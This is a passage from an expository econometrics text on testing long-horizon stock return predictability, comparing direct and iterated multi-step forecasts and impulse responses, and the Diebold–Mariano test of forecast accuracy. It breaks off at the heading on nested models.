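The equity premium is the return on stocks minus the return on Treasury bills. Using data from 1926 to 2017, Xu finds that the dividend-price ratio does not significantly predict the premium at any horizon under the implied test, whether the data are monthly, quarterly or yearly. The Newey–West test is significant at most horizons, but the simulations suggest that this is because it rejects too often. The one-year slope is 0.060, and the five-year slope is 0.301 when estimated directly and 0.246 when implied by the one-step model. Adding the Treasury bill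 rate as a second predictor does not change the conclusion in the yearly data.

Other predictors do better. In quarterly data from 1952, the ratio of consumption to wealth is significant at the 5 percent level at almost all horizons by every test except Hjalmarsson's. In monthly data from 1973 to 2014, four variables are significant at around the 5 percent level at horizons of up to four years by the implied test:

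- the short interest index, which measures how many shares investors have sold short
- the return on long-term government bonds
- the gap between long and short interest rates
- the default return spread, which is the return on corporate bonds minus that on government bonds

Only the implied test finds that the default return spread predicts at long horizons. Xu attributes this to the test's greater power. But the spread barely persists from one quarter to the next, with an estimated rho of −0.05. Its one-quarter slope is 0.47, and the formula gives 0.45 at 16 quarters. The four-year result is therefore the one-quarter result plus the assumption that the spread has almost no effect on expected returns after the first quarter.

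### What the implied test takes for granted

That assumption can fail in either direction. Suppose that x is i.i.d. and that its effect on returns reverses after one period:

y(t) = beta x(t−1) − beta x(t−2) + u(t)

The one-step slope is beta, so the implied slope is beta at every horizon. In a large enough sample, the implied test therefore rejects at every horizon. But the true slope for the sum of the next h values is zero from h = 2 onwards, because the second effect cancels the first. A bond-market disturbance that moves stock prices for a month and then fades could produce this pattern.

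The implied test can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a real effect, when x predicts y only through another variable. In the earlier example where x predicts z and z predicts y, the one-step slope on x is zero and the two-step slope is 0.2. If the one-step model uses x alone, the true value of the implied slope is zero at every horizon, so the test misses the effect however long the sample.

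The direct regression estimates the h-step slope in both examples because it does not derive that slope from anything else. Its standard error must still allow for any correlation in the scores. The implied test needs the right one-step dynamics for both the outcome and the predictor, including the right number of lags and any other variables that belong in the system. Xu acknowledges that validity depends on modelling the predictor's autocorrelation correctly, and Hodrick, who preferred the VAR to his other two methods, noted that his simulations treated the number of lags as known. The next section covers how accurate VAR-based confidence intervals are when the lags are wrong.

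In a test of a zero slope with one predictor, an error in rho is less serious than an error in the equation for y, because if beta is zero, the implied slope is zero for any rho. A wrong rho then affects the test mainly through the critical values, although it would also distort a confidence interval for the size of the slope.

### Are rising slopes and R-squared extra evidence?

Many researchers have treated the long-horizon results as the strongest evidence that stock returns are predictable. In a standard textbook, Campbell, Lo and MacKinlay call the monthly results unimpressive. They contrast the monthly R-squared (the share of variance explained), which never exceeds 2 percent, with 14 percent at two years and 26 percent at four.

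Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, object that these regressions nearly repeat one another. Under the null with constant variance, the covariance between the one-step slope and the direct h-step slope has a factor of S. The variances have factors of 1 and, for the direct slope, the value in the table above. The correlation between the two estimates is therefore

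S / √(direct factor)

At h = 2 this correlation is √((1 + rho)/2), which is 0.988 with rho = 0.953, their estimate for the yearly dividend yield. The correlation is 0.945 between the one- and five-year slopes and 0.996 between the four- and five-year slopes. If rho were 0, the one- and five-year slopes would have a correlation of only 0.45, so the predictor's persistence contributes more to their correlation than the overlap in returns does.

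This happens because an unusually high return in one year enters five overlapping five-year returns, and a persistent predictor has nearly the same value at the start of all five. The five-year regression therefore counts any chance link between that return and the predictor about five times, while the one-year regression counts it once.

The slopes should therefore rise with the horizon by chance alone. Given a one-year slope, the expected h-year slope under the null is S times that slope, and the expected R-squared is S²/h times the one-year R-squared.

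| Horizon in years | Expected slope ratio under the null | Average ratio in simulations | Ratio in US data, 1926–2004 | Expected R-squared ratio under the null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.80 | 2.98 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 3.59 | 3.53 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 4.55 | 4.32 | 3.99 | 4.14 |

*Slopes and R-squared of regressions on the dividend yield, relative to the one-year regression*

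The implied slope is also S times the one-step slope. Once we know the one-year estimate, we therefore expect the same pattern under the null and the usual predictive model, so finding it can't help us choose between them.

A joint test makes this concrete. With one- and two-year slopes b1 and b2, the Wald statistic for the hypothesis that both are zero is

(n Var[x] / sigma²) × [b1² + (b2 − (1 + rho) b1)² / (1 − rho²)]

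The second term measures how far the two-year slope is from the value implied by the one-year slope. In the US data b1 is 0.131 and b2 is 0.257, against an implied 0.256, so the second regression adds less than 1 percent to the statistic, while the 5 percent critical value rises from 3.84 to 5.99. When Boudoukh and colleagues tested five horizons jointly using simulated critical values, none of the standard predictors was significant even at the 10 percent level. Two newer variables, a dividend yield that includes share repurchases and the share of equity in new securities issues, were significant.

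A long horizon can be informative when the predictor is persistent, because the divisor 1 − rho² in the same formula is then small. A two-year slope that departs modestly from the expected pattern therefore raises the statistic a great deal. Such a departure would mean that the simple one-step model is wrong, as in the examples of reversal and delay.

### Can a longer horizon increase power?

Tests at different horizons can differ in power even when their estimates are highly correlated, because the correlation is not perfect and the standard errors change with the horizon. When returns have a persistent predictable component, as in Campbell's *Why Long Horizons?* (2001), a longer horizon can raise both the R-squared and the approximate slope, which measures how quickly evidence against a false null accumulates as the sample grows. In Campbell's simulations, long-horizon tests had serious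 size distortions with the usual critical values, but some kept a power advantage after he corrected for size.

The gain may come from mean reversion. If a fall in prices raises the dividend yield, and a high yield predicts high returns, then later returns partly make up for bad ones. The variance of long-horizon returns then grows more slowly than the horizon, which makes predictable movements easier to see.

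Hodrick's simulations with predictable returns suggest that longer horizons improve the test, but only to a limited extent. With standard error 1B and simulated critical values, his test missed the predictability in 5.0 percent of samples at one month, 1.4 percent at 12 months, 3.1 percent at 24 months, 8.4 percent at 36 months and, as already reported, 13.9 percent at 48 months. The test did best at about a year, and at three and four years it did worse than at one month.

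Cochrane makes a stronger claim for implied slopes at very long horizons. He sums all future yearly returns, weighting the return j years ahead by about 0.96^(j−1). The implied slope of this sum is beta/(1 − 0.96 rho), or a little over 1 in data from 1927 to 2004. He simulated 50,000 samples in which returns were unpredictable and rho was 0.941, the value estimated from the data. The one-year slope exceeded its estimate from the actual data in 22 percent of samples, but the long-run slope did so in fewer than 2 percent.

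This works because the estimates of beta and rho are strongly negatively correlated across samples. When the estimate of beta is large by chance, the estimate of rho is usually small, so the long-run slope is unremarkable. In the real data both estimates are large, which rarely happens under the null.

| Horizon in years | Direct, rho = 0.94 | Direct, rho = 0.99 | Implied, rho = 0.94 | Implied, rho = 0.99 |
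|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 28% | 29% | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 16% | 16% | 10% | 15% |
| 15 | 4.4% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 12% |
| 20 | 4.7% | 5.2% | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| No limit | – | – | 1.8% | 7.3% |

*Share of Cochrane's simulated samples, with unpredictable returns, in which the slope of the weighted sum exceeded its value in the data*

At horizons up to five years, these figures are consistent with the sceptics' view. The direct regression gives weaker evidence than the one-year regression, and the implied slope gives only slightly stronger evidence. The figures for direct regressions at 15 and 20 years are low because the estimated slopes happen to be much larger than the implied ones. They also come from a sample of 78 years, which contains only about four separate 20-year periods.

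### Do the premises hold?

Cochrane's argument requires a negative correlation between shocks to returns and shocks to the dividend yield, and an upper limit on rho. The first premise is secure. The correlation is −0.70 in his data, and it nearly follows from the definition of a return, because price changes drive both shocks. He calculates that dividend growth would need a volatility of 25 percent a year, instead of the observed 14, for the two shocks to be uncorrelated.

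The second premise is also reasonable. If the log dividend yield were a random walk with its measured volatility, a price-dividend ratio of 25 today could plausibly be anywhere between 1.2 and 500 in a century, and markets have never come near such extremes. But the result depends on how close to one rho may be. The least-squares estimate of 0.941 is biased downwards by about (1 + 3 rho)/n, which is 0.05 with 78 years of data, so a better guess is about 0.99. At that value, the long-run slope exceeds its value in the actual data in 6 to 7 percent of samples for real returns and about 3 percent for returns in excess of Treasury bills. This is still much stronger evidence than the one-year slope gives, but much weaker than the headline figure.

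Cochrane agrees that the power "has nothing to do with the horizon per se". The long-run slope conveniently combines two one-year estimates, and a one-year regression of dividend growth on the dividend yield gives nearly the same result. If returns are unpredictable, a high yield must forecast low dividend growth, but in the data it does not. The extra evidence therefore comes from what the researcher knows about the predictor's persistence, not from observing returns over longer periods.

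For the same reason, Cochrane calls the correlation across horizons that Boudoukh and colleagues emphasize interesting but tangential. Their formula is correct under the null, but it compares direct slopes in large samples, where rho is effectively known. His test uses the uncertainty about rho that remains in a 78-year sample. Boudoukh and colleagues are still right to criticize reading rising one- to five-year slopes as if each were a new finding.

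Xu's yearly tests stop at five years, so the fact that they did not find predictability from the dividend-price ratio does not contradict Cochrane's results either. But the newer data do weaken Cochrane's case for long-run predictability. His long-run slope for excess returns was 1.23, while Xu's yearly data to 2017 give only about 0.45 (with beta = 0.060 and rho = 0.898).

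## Which forecasts better, the direct or the iterated?

In macroeconomic data, iterated forecasts are usually slightly more accurate than direct ones if the one-step model has enough lags, and their advantage grows with the horizon. But a researcher who wants a confidence interval for an h-step slope is safer with a direct regression, because an iterated estimate can be very precise but biased.

### Three sources of error

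Let m be the best possible forecast of y(t+h) given I(t). Let f* be the forecast that a method would give with unlimited data, and f the one it gives in the actual sample. The forecast error has three parts:

y(t+h) − f = [y(t+h) − m] + [m − f*] + [f* − f]

The expected squared error is almost equal to the sum of the average squares of these three brackets, which are the unavoidable error, the squared bias and the estimation error. The first bracket has an expected value of zero given I(t), so its products with the other two average to zero. The product of the last two is small on average if the estimates centre on their large-sample values.

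The unavoidable error is the same for both methods. A direct regression minimizes the squared h-step error, so with unlimited data it finds the best linear forecast that its predictors allow. Its squared bias is therefore no larger than that of an iterated linear forecast from the same predictors. If the one-step model is right, however, the iterated method has less estimation error because it uses the data more efficiently.

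### When the one-step model is right

Take the AR(1) with mean zero, y(t) = rho y(t−1) + u(t), where the errors are i.i.d. with variance sigma². The one-step slope has a large-sample variance of (1 − rho²)/n. A small error in rho changes rho² by 2 rho times as much, so the iterated two-step slope has a variance, multiplied by n, of

4 rho² (1 − rho²)

The direct regression has the error rho u(t+1) + u(t+2). Its score has variance (1 + rho²) sigma² Var[y], and neighbouring scores have a covariance of rho² sigma² Var[y]. Adding twice the covariance and dividing by the squared variance of y gives

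(1 − rho²)(1 + 3 rho²)

At rho = 0.5 the two values are 0.75 and 1.31, and at rho = 0.9 they are 0.62 and 0.65. The difference is always (1 − rho²)². As in the comparison with the implied test, the direct estimate equals the iterated one plus noise. Here the noise comes from the part of y(t−2) that y(t−1) does not predict, which is small when the series is persistent.

For a general horizon, the iterated value is h² rho^(2h−2) (1 − rho²), and the direct value is (1 + rho²)(1 − rho^(2h))/(1 − rho²) − 2h rho^(2h).

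| h | rho | Iterated slope | Direct slope | Extra squared error of the direct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.63 | 1.4% |
| 12 | 0.5 | under 0.001 | 1.67 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 1.98 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 0.9 | 2.69 | 6.85 | 4.4% |

*Large-sample variance of the slope, multiplied by n, and the resulting increase in mean squared forecast error with 100 observations*

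The values in the last column are small because most of the forecast error is unavoidable. At rho = 0.5 and h = 2, the unavoidable part is 1.25 sigma². With 100 observations, estimation error adds 0.010 sigma² to the iterated forecast and 0.0175 sigma² to the direct one. Models with more lags or variables have more coefficients to estimate, which widens the gap.

The gap also widens with the horizon. At rho = 0.5, the true slope 12 steps ahead is almost zero, and the iterated method computes a near-zero slope from the one-step estimate alone. The direct method estimates the 12-step slope separately, and sampling noise moves that estimate away from zero.

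### When the one-step model is wrong

The earlier moving average, y(t) = e(t) + 0.5 e(t−1), is predictable one step ahead but not two, so its true two-step slope is zero. If e(t) is i.i.d. with mean zero and variance one, y has variance 1.25 and first autocorrelation 0.4.

A forecaster who fits an AR(1) will find a one-step slope of about 0.4 and an iterated two-step slope of about 0.16. In a large sample, the mean squared error of the two-step forecast is then

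1.25 × (1 + 0.16²) = 1.282

instead of the 1.25 that a direct regression achieves. More data do not remove this loss of 0.032, whereas the direct method's extra estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The direct forecast becomes the more accurate one at roughly 35 observations.

Using more lags can reduce the iterated method's loss. With two lags instead of one, the loss falls from 0.032 to 0.009, and with four it falls to 0.0005. When the forecast weights halve at each lag, a long autoregression is nearly exact. A forecaster whose one-step model is wrong can therefore switch to the direct method or add lags, but both increase estimation error.

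### What happened with 170 US series

Theory does not determine which error is larger in practice, so Marcellino and colleagues compared the two methods on 170 monthly US macroeconomic series from 1959 to 2002. They differenced the series that drift, fitted autoregressions, and made forecasts 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, in most cases starting in January 1979. They re-estimated the models at each forecast date, using only the data up to that date.

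They either fixed the number of lags at four or twelve, or chose it from zero to twelve with the AIC or the BIC. Both criteria reward fit and penalize extra lags, but the BIC penalizes them more heavily and so picks shorter models. The table shows the mean squared error of the direct forecast divided by that of the iterated forecast with the same lag rule, so a value below one favours the direct method.

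| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | BIC | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | AIC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
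| All others (135) | BIC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| All others (135) | AIC | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| All others (135) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

*Average ratio of direct to iterated mean squared forecast error in the study by Marcellino and colleagues*

For output, employment, interest rates and the other series in the larger group, direct forecasts are never better on average than iterated ones, and at 24 months they are 7 to 11 percent worse. For prices, wages and money, direct forecasts are clearly better than iterated forecasts from short autoregressions, but not than those from long ones.

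The moving-average example may explain why the direct method sometimes does better. Marcellino and colleagues took the eight wage and price series on which the direct method most improved on a four-lag iterated forecast, and fitted models with a moving-average term. Its coefficient ranged from 0.50 to 0.94 in absolute value. At 0.9, each weight in the exact one-step forecast is only a tenth smaller than the one before, so a four-lag model leaves out many lags that still matter.

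For these series, the number of lags matters more than the choice between direct and iterated forecasts. At 12 months, the four-lag direct forecast had an average squared error 13 percent lower than the four-lag iterated forecast. With twelve lags, the error was lower than that of the same four-lag iterated forecast by 20 percent for the iterated forecast and 21 percent for the direct one. For the other series, going from four to twelve lags made the iterated forecast 1 to 5 percent worse. Choosing the number of lags by AIC worked reasonably well for both groups. Across all 170 series, no other method had a lower average error than iterated forecasts with AIC lags at any of the four horizons.

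Marcellino and colleagues also simulated 200 data sets in which the iterated model was right. With four lags and a three-month horizon, the average ratio across the 170 actual series was 0.99, and fewer than 0.5 percent of the simulations gave a ratio that low. Four-lag models are therefore wrong for some of the series, but correcting the mistake at that horizon improves the forecast by only 1 percent on average. With twelve lags, the actual average ratios were higher than in almost all the simulations, so the direct method did even worse than estimation error would imply if the iterated model were right, and the simulations do not show why.

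The direct method's relative performance improved slightly in the second half of the forecast period, when the models were estimated on more data. This also supports the view that estimation error is the method's main weakness.

These results conflict with much of the earlier theory. Bhansali proved in 1996 that if the true number of lags is infinite, direct forecasts with lags chosen by AIC achieve a large-sample accuracy that no iterated forecast can match. Because this assumption is realistic, many theorists preferred the direct method. But the proof applies to samples large enough for small biases to matter more than estimation error, and a few decades of monthly data are evidently not enough for most of these series.

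### More variables and conditional forecasts

In the same study, Marcellino and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs of series and forecast each member of a pair from the past of both. The additional coefficients hurt the direct method. When AIC chose the lags and the horizon was 24 months, the direct method's average squared error was 15 percent above that of the iterated VAR, compared with 9 percent when they forecast each series from its own past alone.

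Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reached similar conclusions from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*. Iterated forecasts do better when estimation error is important, as in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may do better when the model's dynamics are wrong. They also forecast the 170 series with a factor-augmented VAR, which adds a few summary series extracted from a large data set. This improved the forecasts of many variables, mostly at short horizons, so adding information about the rest of the economy may help more than switching between direct and iterated forecasts.

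McCracken and McGillicuddy (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, extended the comparison to forecasts that take the future path of another variable as given. For example, a central bank might forecast inflation on the assumption that its interest rate follows a stated path. Over a period similar to that of the 2006 study, iterated forecasts were again slightly better, with significant gains only at the longer horizons. In data from the Great Moderation, the calm period that began in the mid-1980s, the direct method did much better than before, especially for nominal variables such as prices. The ranking for a given series can therefore change with the sample period. The next section covers formal tests of whether a difference in accuracy is more than luck.

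### An accurate forecast can come from a wrong slope

Researchers often want the h-step slope itself, either to test whether it is zero or to measure how a shock spreads through the economy. For these purposes, a bias in the estimated slope can be serious even if it hardly affects the forecasts.

In the moving-average example with normal shocks and 1,000 observations, the fitted AR(1) implies a two-step error variance of 1.22, but the actual variance is 1.28. A nominal 90 percent forecast interval will therefore contain the future value about 89 percent of the time, and users of the forecasts are unlikely to notice a problem. However, the iterated slope will be close to 0.16, with a standard error of 0.023, while the true two-step slope is zero. A 90 percent confidence interval based on the iterated slope will almost never contain the true value, and an implied test of the kind described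 in the previous section will find two-step predictability in nearly every sample.

The two intervals behave so differently because the forecast interval has to cover the unavoidable error, which is large compared with the bias, whereas the confidence interval covers only the estimation error. The confidence interval therefore gets narrower as the sample grows, while the bias stays the same.

### The same trade-off for responses to shocks

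Macroeconomists meet this problem when they estimate impulse responses, the effects of a one-unit shock today on later values of a series. They can use local projections, which are direct regressions, or iterate a VAR. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Local Projections or VARs?*, a primer on the choice, illustrate it with the series

y(t) = rho y(t−1) + e(t) + alpha e(t−1)

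where rho = 0.85, alpha = 0.1 and the shocks are i.i.d. and normal. The true response after h periods is rho^h + alpha rho^(h−1), or 0.8075 at h = 2. A researcher who fits an AR(1) leaves out the moving-average term, which accounts for only about 1 percent of the variance of the model's error.

For small alpha, the iterated response has an approximate large-sample bias of

h rho^(h−1) (1 − rho²) alpha − rho^(h−1) alpha

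One term in the expression arises because the omitted component raises the estimate of rho by about (1 − rho²) alpha, and iterating multiplies that error by h rho^(h−1). The other arises because the component also adds alpha rho^(h−1) to the true response, and the powers of a single coefficient leave this out.

The direct regression of y(t+h) on y(t), with y(t−1) as a control, has almost no bias but a larger variance. If we insert the primer's sample size of 240 into the large-sample formulas, we get these values:

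| h | Bias, iterated | Standard error, iterated | Root mean squared error, iterated | Root mean squared error, direct | Coverage of a 90% interval, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.072 | 0.034 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 32% |
| 2 | −0.038 | 0.058 | 0.069 | 0.085 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.105 | 90% |
| 12 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.079 | 0.121 | 85% |
| 24 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.123 | 82% |

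*Approximate values for the response to a shock when rho = 0.85, alpha = 0.1 and n = 240; the direct interval covers the true response about 90 percent of the time at every horizon*

From two steps onwards, the iterated estimate is typically closer to the truth than the direct one, and at 24 steps its typical error is a fifth as large. But its interval misses the true response more often than it should, except around four steps, where the two terms of the bias nearly cancel. At one step, the iterated estimate has the larger typical error and its interval misses more often, because the direct regression controls for a lag that the AR(1) omits.

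### Why the direct regression is robust

The control for y(t−1) in the direct regression is the lag augmentation of an earlier section, where it simplified the standard errors. Here it also protects the estimate from bias. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic*, explain this with the textbook formula for omitted variables. When a regression leaves out some older lags, the bias in the slope is proportional to the product of two quantities:

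- the effect of the omitted lags on the outcome
- the correlation of those lags with the part of the tested variable that the controls do not explain

If the main lags are among the controls, both quantities are small, so their product is very small. This property is called double robustness because the bias disappears if either quantity is zero. The bias of an iterated estimate is proportional to the size of the misspecification rather than its square.

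In the example with alpha = 0.1, the true two-step value is 0.8075. With unlimited data, the direct regression with the extra lag would give 0.8069, the iterated AR(1) would give 0.763, and a direct regression without the extra lag would give 0.742. The last is the least accurate because, without the extra lag, y(t) stands for old shocks as well as the latest one.

But 0.742 is the right slope for the best linear forecast of y(t+2) from y(t) alone. The forecast should use any information y(t) contains about old shocks, whereas an estimate of a new shock's effect has to exclude it. The two tasks therefore need different regressions, even when both are direct.

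The formal result behind this protection requires the omitted terms to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the sample size n grows. Terms that meet this condition can still be large enough for a specification test to detect them almost surely in a large sample. If the researcher omits a strong predictor, the direct estimate can be badly biased too.

### How bad can an iterated interval be?

Suppose that lagged shocks account for a share M of the variance of the VAR's error. In the example, M is about 0.01. The 2024 paper proves that, in large samples, the bias of the iterated estimate divided by its standard error is at most

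√(nM) × √(r² − 1)

where r is the standard error of the direct estimate divided by that of the iterated one. Some pattern of lagged shocks reaches this limit in every case. The number of variables, the number of lags and the horizon matter only through r.

The primer applies the formula to a sample of 100 with M = 0.01 and an iterated standard error 0.4 times the direct one, so r = 2.5. Montiel Olea and colleagues chose the ratio of 0.4 because it is roughly the median at horizons of more than a year in their replications of four studies of US policy and technology shocks. The bias can then be 2.29 standard errors, in which case a 90 percent interval contains the true response only 26 percent of the time.

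A specification test would probably not reveal the problem. One natural test compares the direct and iterated estimates and rejects the VAR if they are too far apart. The formulas imply that, in the worst case, the power of a test with an intended size of 10 percent depends only on nM. When nM is 1, as in this example, the test detects the misspecification in 26 percent of samples.

The bound also implies that the iterated estimate is safe from bias only when r is close to one. A researcher can bring r close to one by adding lags. If the main dynamics involve p lags, a VAR with at least p + h lags has no large-sample bias at horizon h, but its standard error is then the same as that of the local projection. A researcher can instead keep the short VAR and widen its interval to allow for the worst possible bias, but Montiel Olea and colleagues found that this usually makes the interval wider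 than the direct one.

The bias is typically smaller than in this worst case. In the table above, the two-step bias is 0.65 standard errors, below the bound of 1.66.

### Simulated economies

To see what is typical, Montiel Olea and colleagues fitted a model with a few common factors to 207 quarterly US series and used it to build 400 artificial economies of five series each. They simulated each economy 1,000 times. None of these economies follows a VAR with a finite number of lags, so every VAR the researchers fitted was somewhat wrong. The AIC nevertheless chose fewer than two lags on average.

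Some form of VAR usually had the lowest mean squared error, which agrees with the forecasting results of Marcellino and colleagues. The misspecification was sizeable, with √(nM) averaging 2.64 across the stationary economies for VARs with four lags. If its pattern had been close to the worst case, the VARs would have had higher mean squared error than the alternatives, so the typical pattern must do fairly little harm to accuracy.

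With lags chosen by the AIC, the VAR's 90 percent interval contained the true response less than 80 percent of the time in most of the economies, at every horizon beyond two quarters. Local projections had much better coverage, although in the nonstationary economies only the version with bootstrap critical values worked well at long horizons.

Bias affects mean squared error and interval coverage differently, so the two criteria lead to different choices. If an iterated estimate's bias is as large as its standard error, the bias doubles its mean squared error, which may still be lower than that of a noisier direct estimate. But the coverage of its 90 percent interval falls to 74 percent, however noisy the direct estimate is. The primer therefore recommends local projections, or VARs with very many lags, for any study that reports uncertainty, and accepts short VARs for point estimates alone.

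A researcher with good reason to expect smooth, decaying responses may give up a lot of precision by following this advice. The primer's justification is that an interval should be reliable in every plausible economy, including the unusual ones where a short VAR is badly wrong. Anyone who relies on smoothness should state it as an assumption.

### Letting the data choose

Since neither method is always more accurate, some researchers use the data to choose between them. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, developed one criterion for forecasts and another for impulse responses. At each horizon, they use the relevant criterion to choose direct or iterated estimation, the number of lags and the degree of shrinkage. Shrinkage pulls the estimated coefficients towards a prior guess, such as a random walk for each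 series, which reduces noise but adds some bias.

The direct regression minimizes the squared h-step error in the sample, so it always fits at least as well as the iterated model with the same lags. Comparing the two methods' fit therefore doesn't show which forecasts better. The forecast criterion corrects for this by adding a penalty to the sum of squared errors. For the AR(1) with h = 2, one lag and no shrinkage, the penalty is 2 (1 + 3 rho²) sigma² for the direct method and 8 rho² sigma² for the iterated one, a difference of 2 (1 − rho²) sigma².

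If the AR(1) is right, the direct regression lowers the sum of squares by (1 − rho²) sigma² on average, which is half the difference in penalties. The criterion then chooses the direct method by mistake in about 16 percent of large samples, whatever the value of rho. In the simulations by González-Casasús and Schorfheide with a correct seven-variable model, the corresponding share ranged from 6 to 32 percent, and the loss of accuracy was small. When the model was wrong, forecasts chosen by their criterion were substantially more accurate than those from the usual Bayesian approach, which always iterates and chooses the lags and shrinkage by how well the one-step model explains the data.

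Shrinkage also narrows the gap between the methods. In their numerical examples, some shrinkage improved both direct and iterated forecasts. When the degree of shrinkage and the number of lags were chosen well, the two methods' estimates of impulse responses were about equally accurate. A comparison without shrinkage, like the one on the 170 series, may therefore overstate how much the choice of method matters to a forecaster who uses shrinkage.

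The criteria's estimates of each method's accuracy are right on average but remain noisy however large the sample. This is because the theory behind the criteria assumes misspecification so small that its effect is comparable to estimation error, and an effect that small cannot be measured exactly from any sample.

### Averaging the two estimates

A researcher can take a weighted average of the two methods instead of choosing one. The 2024 paper derives the weight that minimizes the largest possible mean squared error when the researcher can put an upper limit on M. The local projection receives a weight of nM/(1 + nM), which is 50 percent if nM is 1 and 80 percent if nM is 4.

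Nemtyrev and Boldea (2026), in *Targeted Local Projections*, estimate the weight from the data, separately at each horizon. The weight on the local projection is

1 − (variance of the direct estimate − its covariance with the iterated one) / (gap between the two estimates)²

or zero if this is negative. A gap much larger than noise would produce is a sign of bias in the VAR, so the average moves towards the local projection. Suppose that the direct standard error is 0.10, the iterated one is 0.04, and the covariance equals the iterated variance, as it does in large samples when both methods use the same lags and the shocks are i.i.d. The numerator is then 0.0084. With a gap of 0.05 the VAR gets all the weight, while with a gap of 0.15 the local projection gets 63 percent.

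In simulations based on a standard model of the US economy, the average had a much lower variance than the local projection at long horizons. Nemtyrev and Boldea also estimated how several US aggregates respond to a change in monetary policy. For hours worked, the direct and iterated estimates were close, so the average gave more weight to the VAR and precision improved more than it did for variables whose estimates differed.

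### Can a mixed estimate have a reliable interval?

Giving the VAR any weight brings in part of its bias, and the bootstrap that Nemtyrev and Boldea use reproduces the variance of the average but not that bias. Their intervals had close to the intended coverage when the VAR had eight lags and the misspecification was mild, but too little when the VAR had one lag. González-Casasús and Schorfheide have the same problem with shrinkage, because an interval centred on a shrunken estimate does not have its stated coverage. The remedy they cite is to use the direct regression without shrinkage.

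A cleverer procedure, such as one that gives a short interval when the VAR is nearly right and a wide one when it is not, is unlikely to avoid this. The misspecification that ruins coverage can be too small to detect, so one cannot reliably tell from the data when the short interval is safe. The primer cites mathematical results from other areas of econometrics which suggest that an interval with guaranteed coverage can be only slightly shorter than that of a plain local projection.

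## How are rival h-step forecasts compared out of sample?

Researchers compare rival forecasts by recreating them at past dates, using only the data available at each date. They then test whether the average difference in accuracy is larger than chance would produce. The standard test is unreliable when one model contains the other, as is usually the case when researchers are testing whether a predictor helps.

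### Forecasting the past

A researcher with 200 months of data might estimate both models on the first 100 months, forecast month 100 + h and record the two errors. The researcher then moves forward one month, re-estimates the models, forecasts month 101 + h, and continues until the forecasts reach month 200. R denotes the number of observations in the first estimation sample, and P denotes the number of forecasts.

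With an expanding window, every estimation sample starts at the first month, so the samples grow. With a rolling window, the researcher drops the oldest month whenever a new one arrives, so the sample stays at 100 months. An expanding window gives more precise estimates if the relationship is stable, while a rolling window adapts sooner if the relationship changes. Estimation error in a rolling window does not shrink to zero as new months arrive, and some of the tests below depend on that.

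### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, work with the difference between the two losses at each date. If the loss is the squared error, this is

d(t) = e1(t+h)² − e2(t+h)²

where e1 and e2 are the errors of the two forecasts. Other losses are allowed, including ones that penalize forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high. The errors may be biased, non-normal and correlated with each other. The statistic is

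DM = average of d / √(V/P), with V = C(0) + 2 [C(1) + … + C(h−1)]

Here C(j) is the estimated covariance between loss differences j periods apart. A positive DM favours forecast 2. If the forecasts are equally accurate, DM is approximately standard normal in large samples.

Suppose eight two-step forecasts give loss differences of 3, 2, −1, 0, 2, 3, 0 and −1. Their average is 1. The squared deviations add to 20, so C(0) is 20/8, or 2.5. The products of neighbouring deviations add to 3, so C(1) is 3/8, or 0.375. Hence V is 2.5 + 2 × 0.375 = 3.25, the standard error is √(3.25/8) = 0.64, and DM is 1.57. Without C(1), DM would be 1.79. A one-sided 5 percent test rejects above 1.645, so it would favour forecast 2 only if the researcher ignored the correlation. Eight forecasts are too few for the normal approximation.

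As with the Hansen–Hodrick standard error, V can be negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show that this often happens with multi-step forecasts in small samples of realistic size. Newey–West weights prevent negative values.

### When the cut-off fails

The sum in V stops at lag h − 1 because the errors of an optimal h-step forecast are a moving average of order h − 1. If the errors of both forecasts are moving averages of the same i.i.d. shocks over h dates, loss differences at least h periods apart are independent.

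But two different forecasts cannot be equally accurate if one of them is optimal given everything both forecasters know. Let g(t) be forecast 1 minus forecast 2. Then e2 = e1 + g, and

d(t) = −2 g(t) e1(t+h) − g(t)²

If forecast 1 is optimal given information that includes forecast 2, the first term averages to zero and the average of d is minus the average of g², which is zero only if the forecasts are identical. Each forecast could still be optimal given its own, narrower information, but in practice many are not.

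For example, suppose y is an AR(1) with mean zero and coefficient 0.8. One forecaster always predicts 1 and the other −1. They are equally accurate, and d(t) is −4y(t+h), which has an autocorrelation of 0.8^k at every lag k. At h = 2 the formula for V gives 2.6 times the variance of d in a large sample, but the correct value is 9 times the variance. A two-sided test with an intended size of 5 percent then rejects about 29 percent of the time. Researchers who doubt that their forecasts are optimal should include more lags.

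### Why nested models cause trouble

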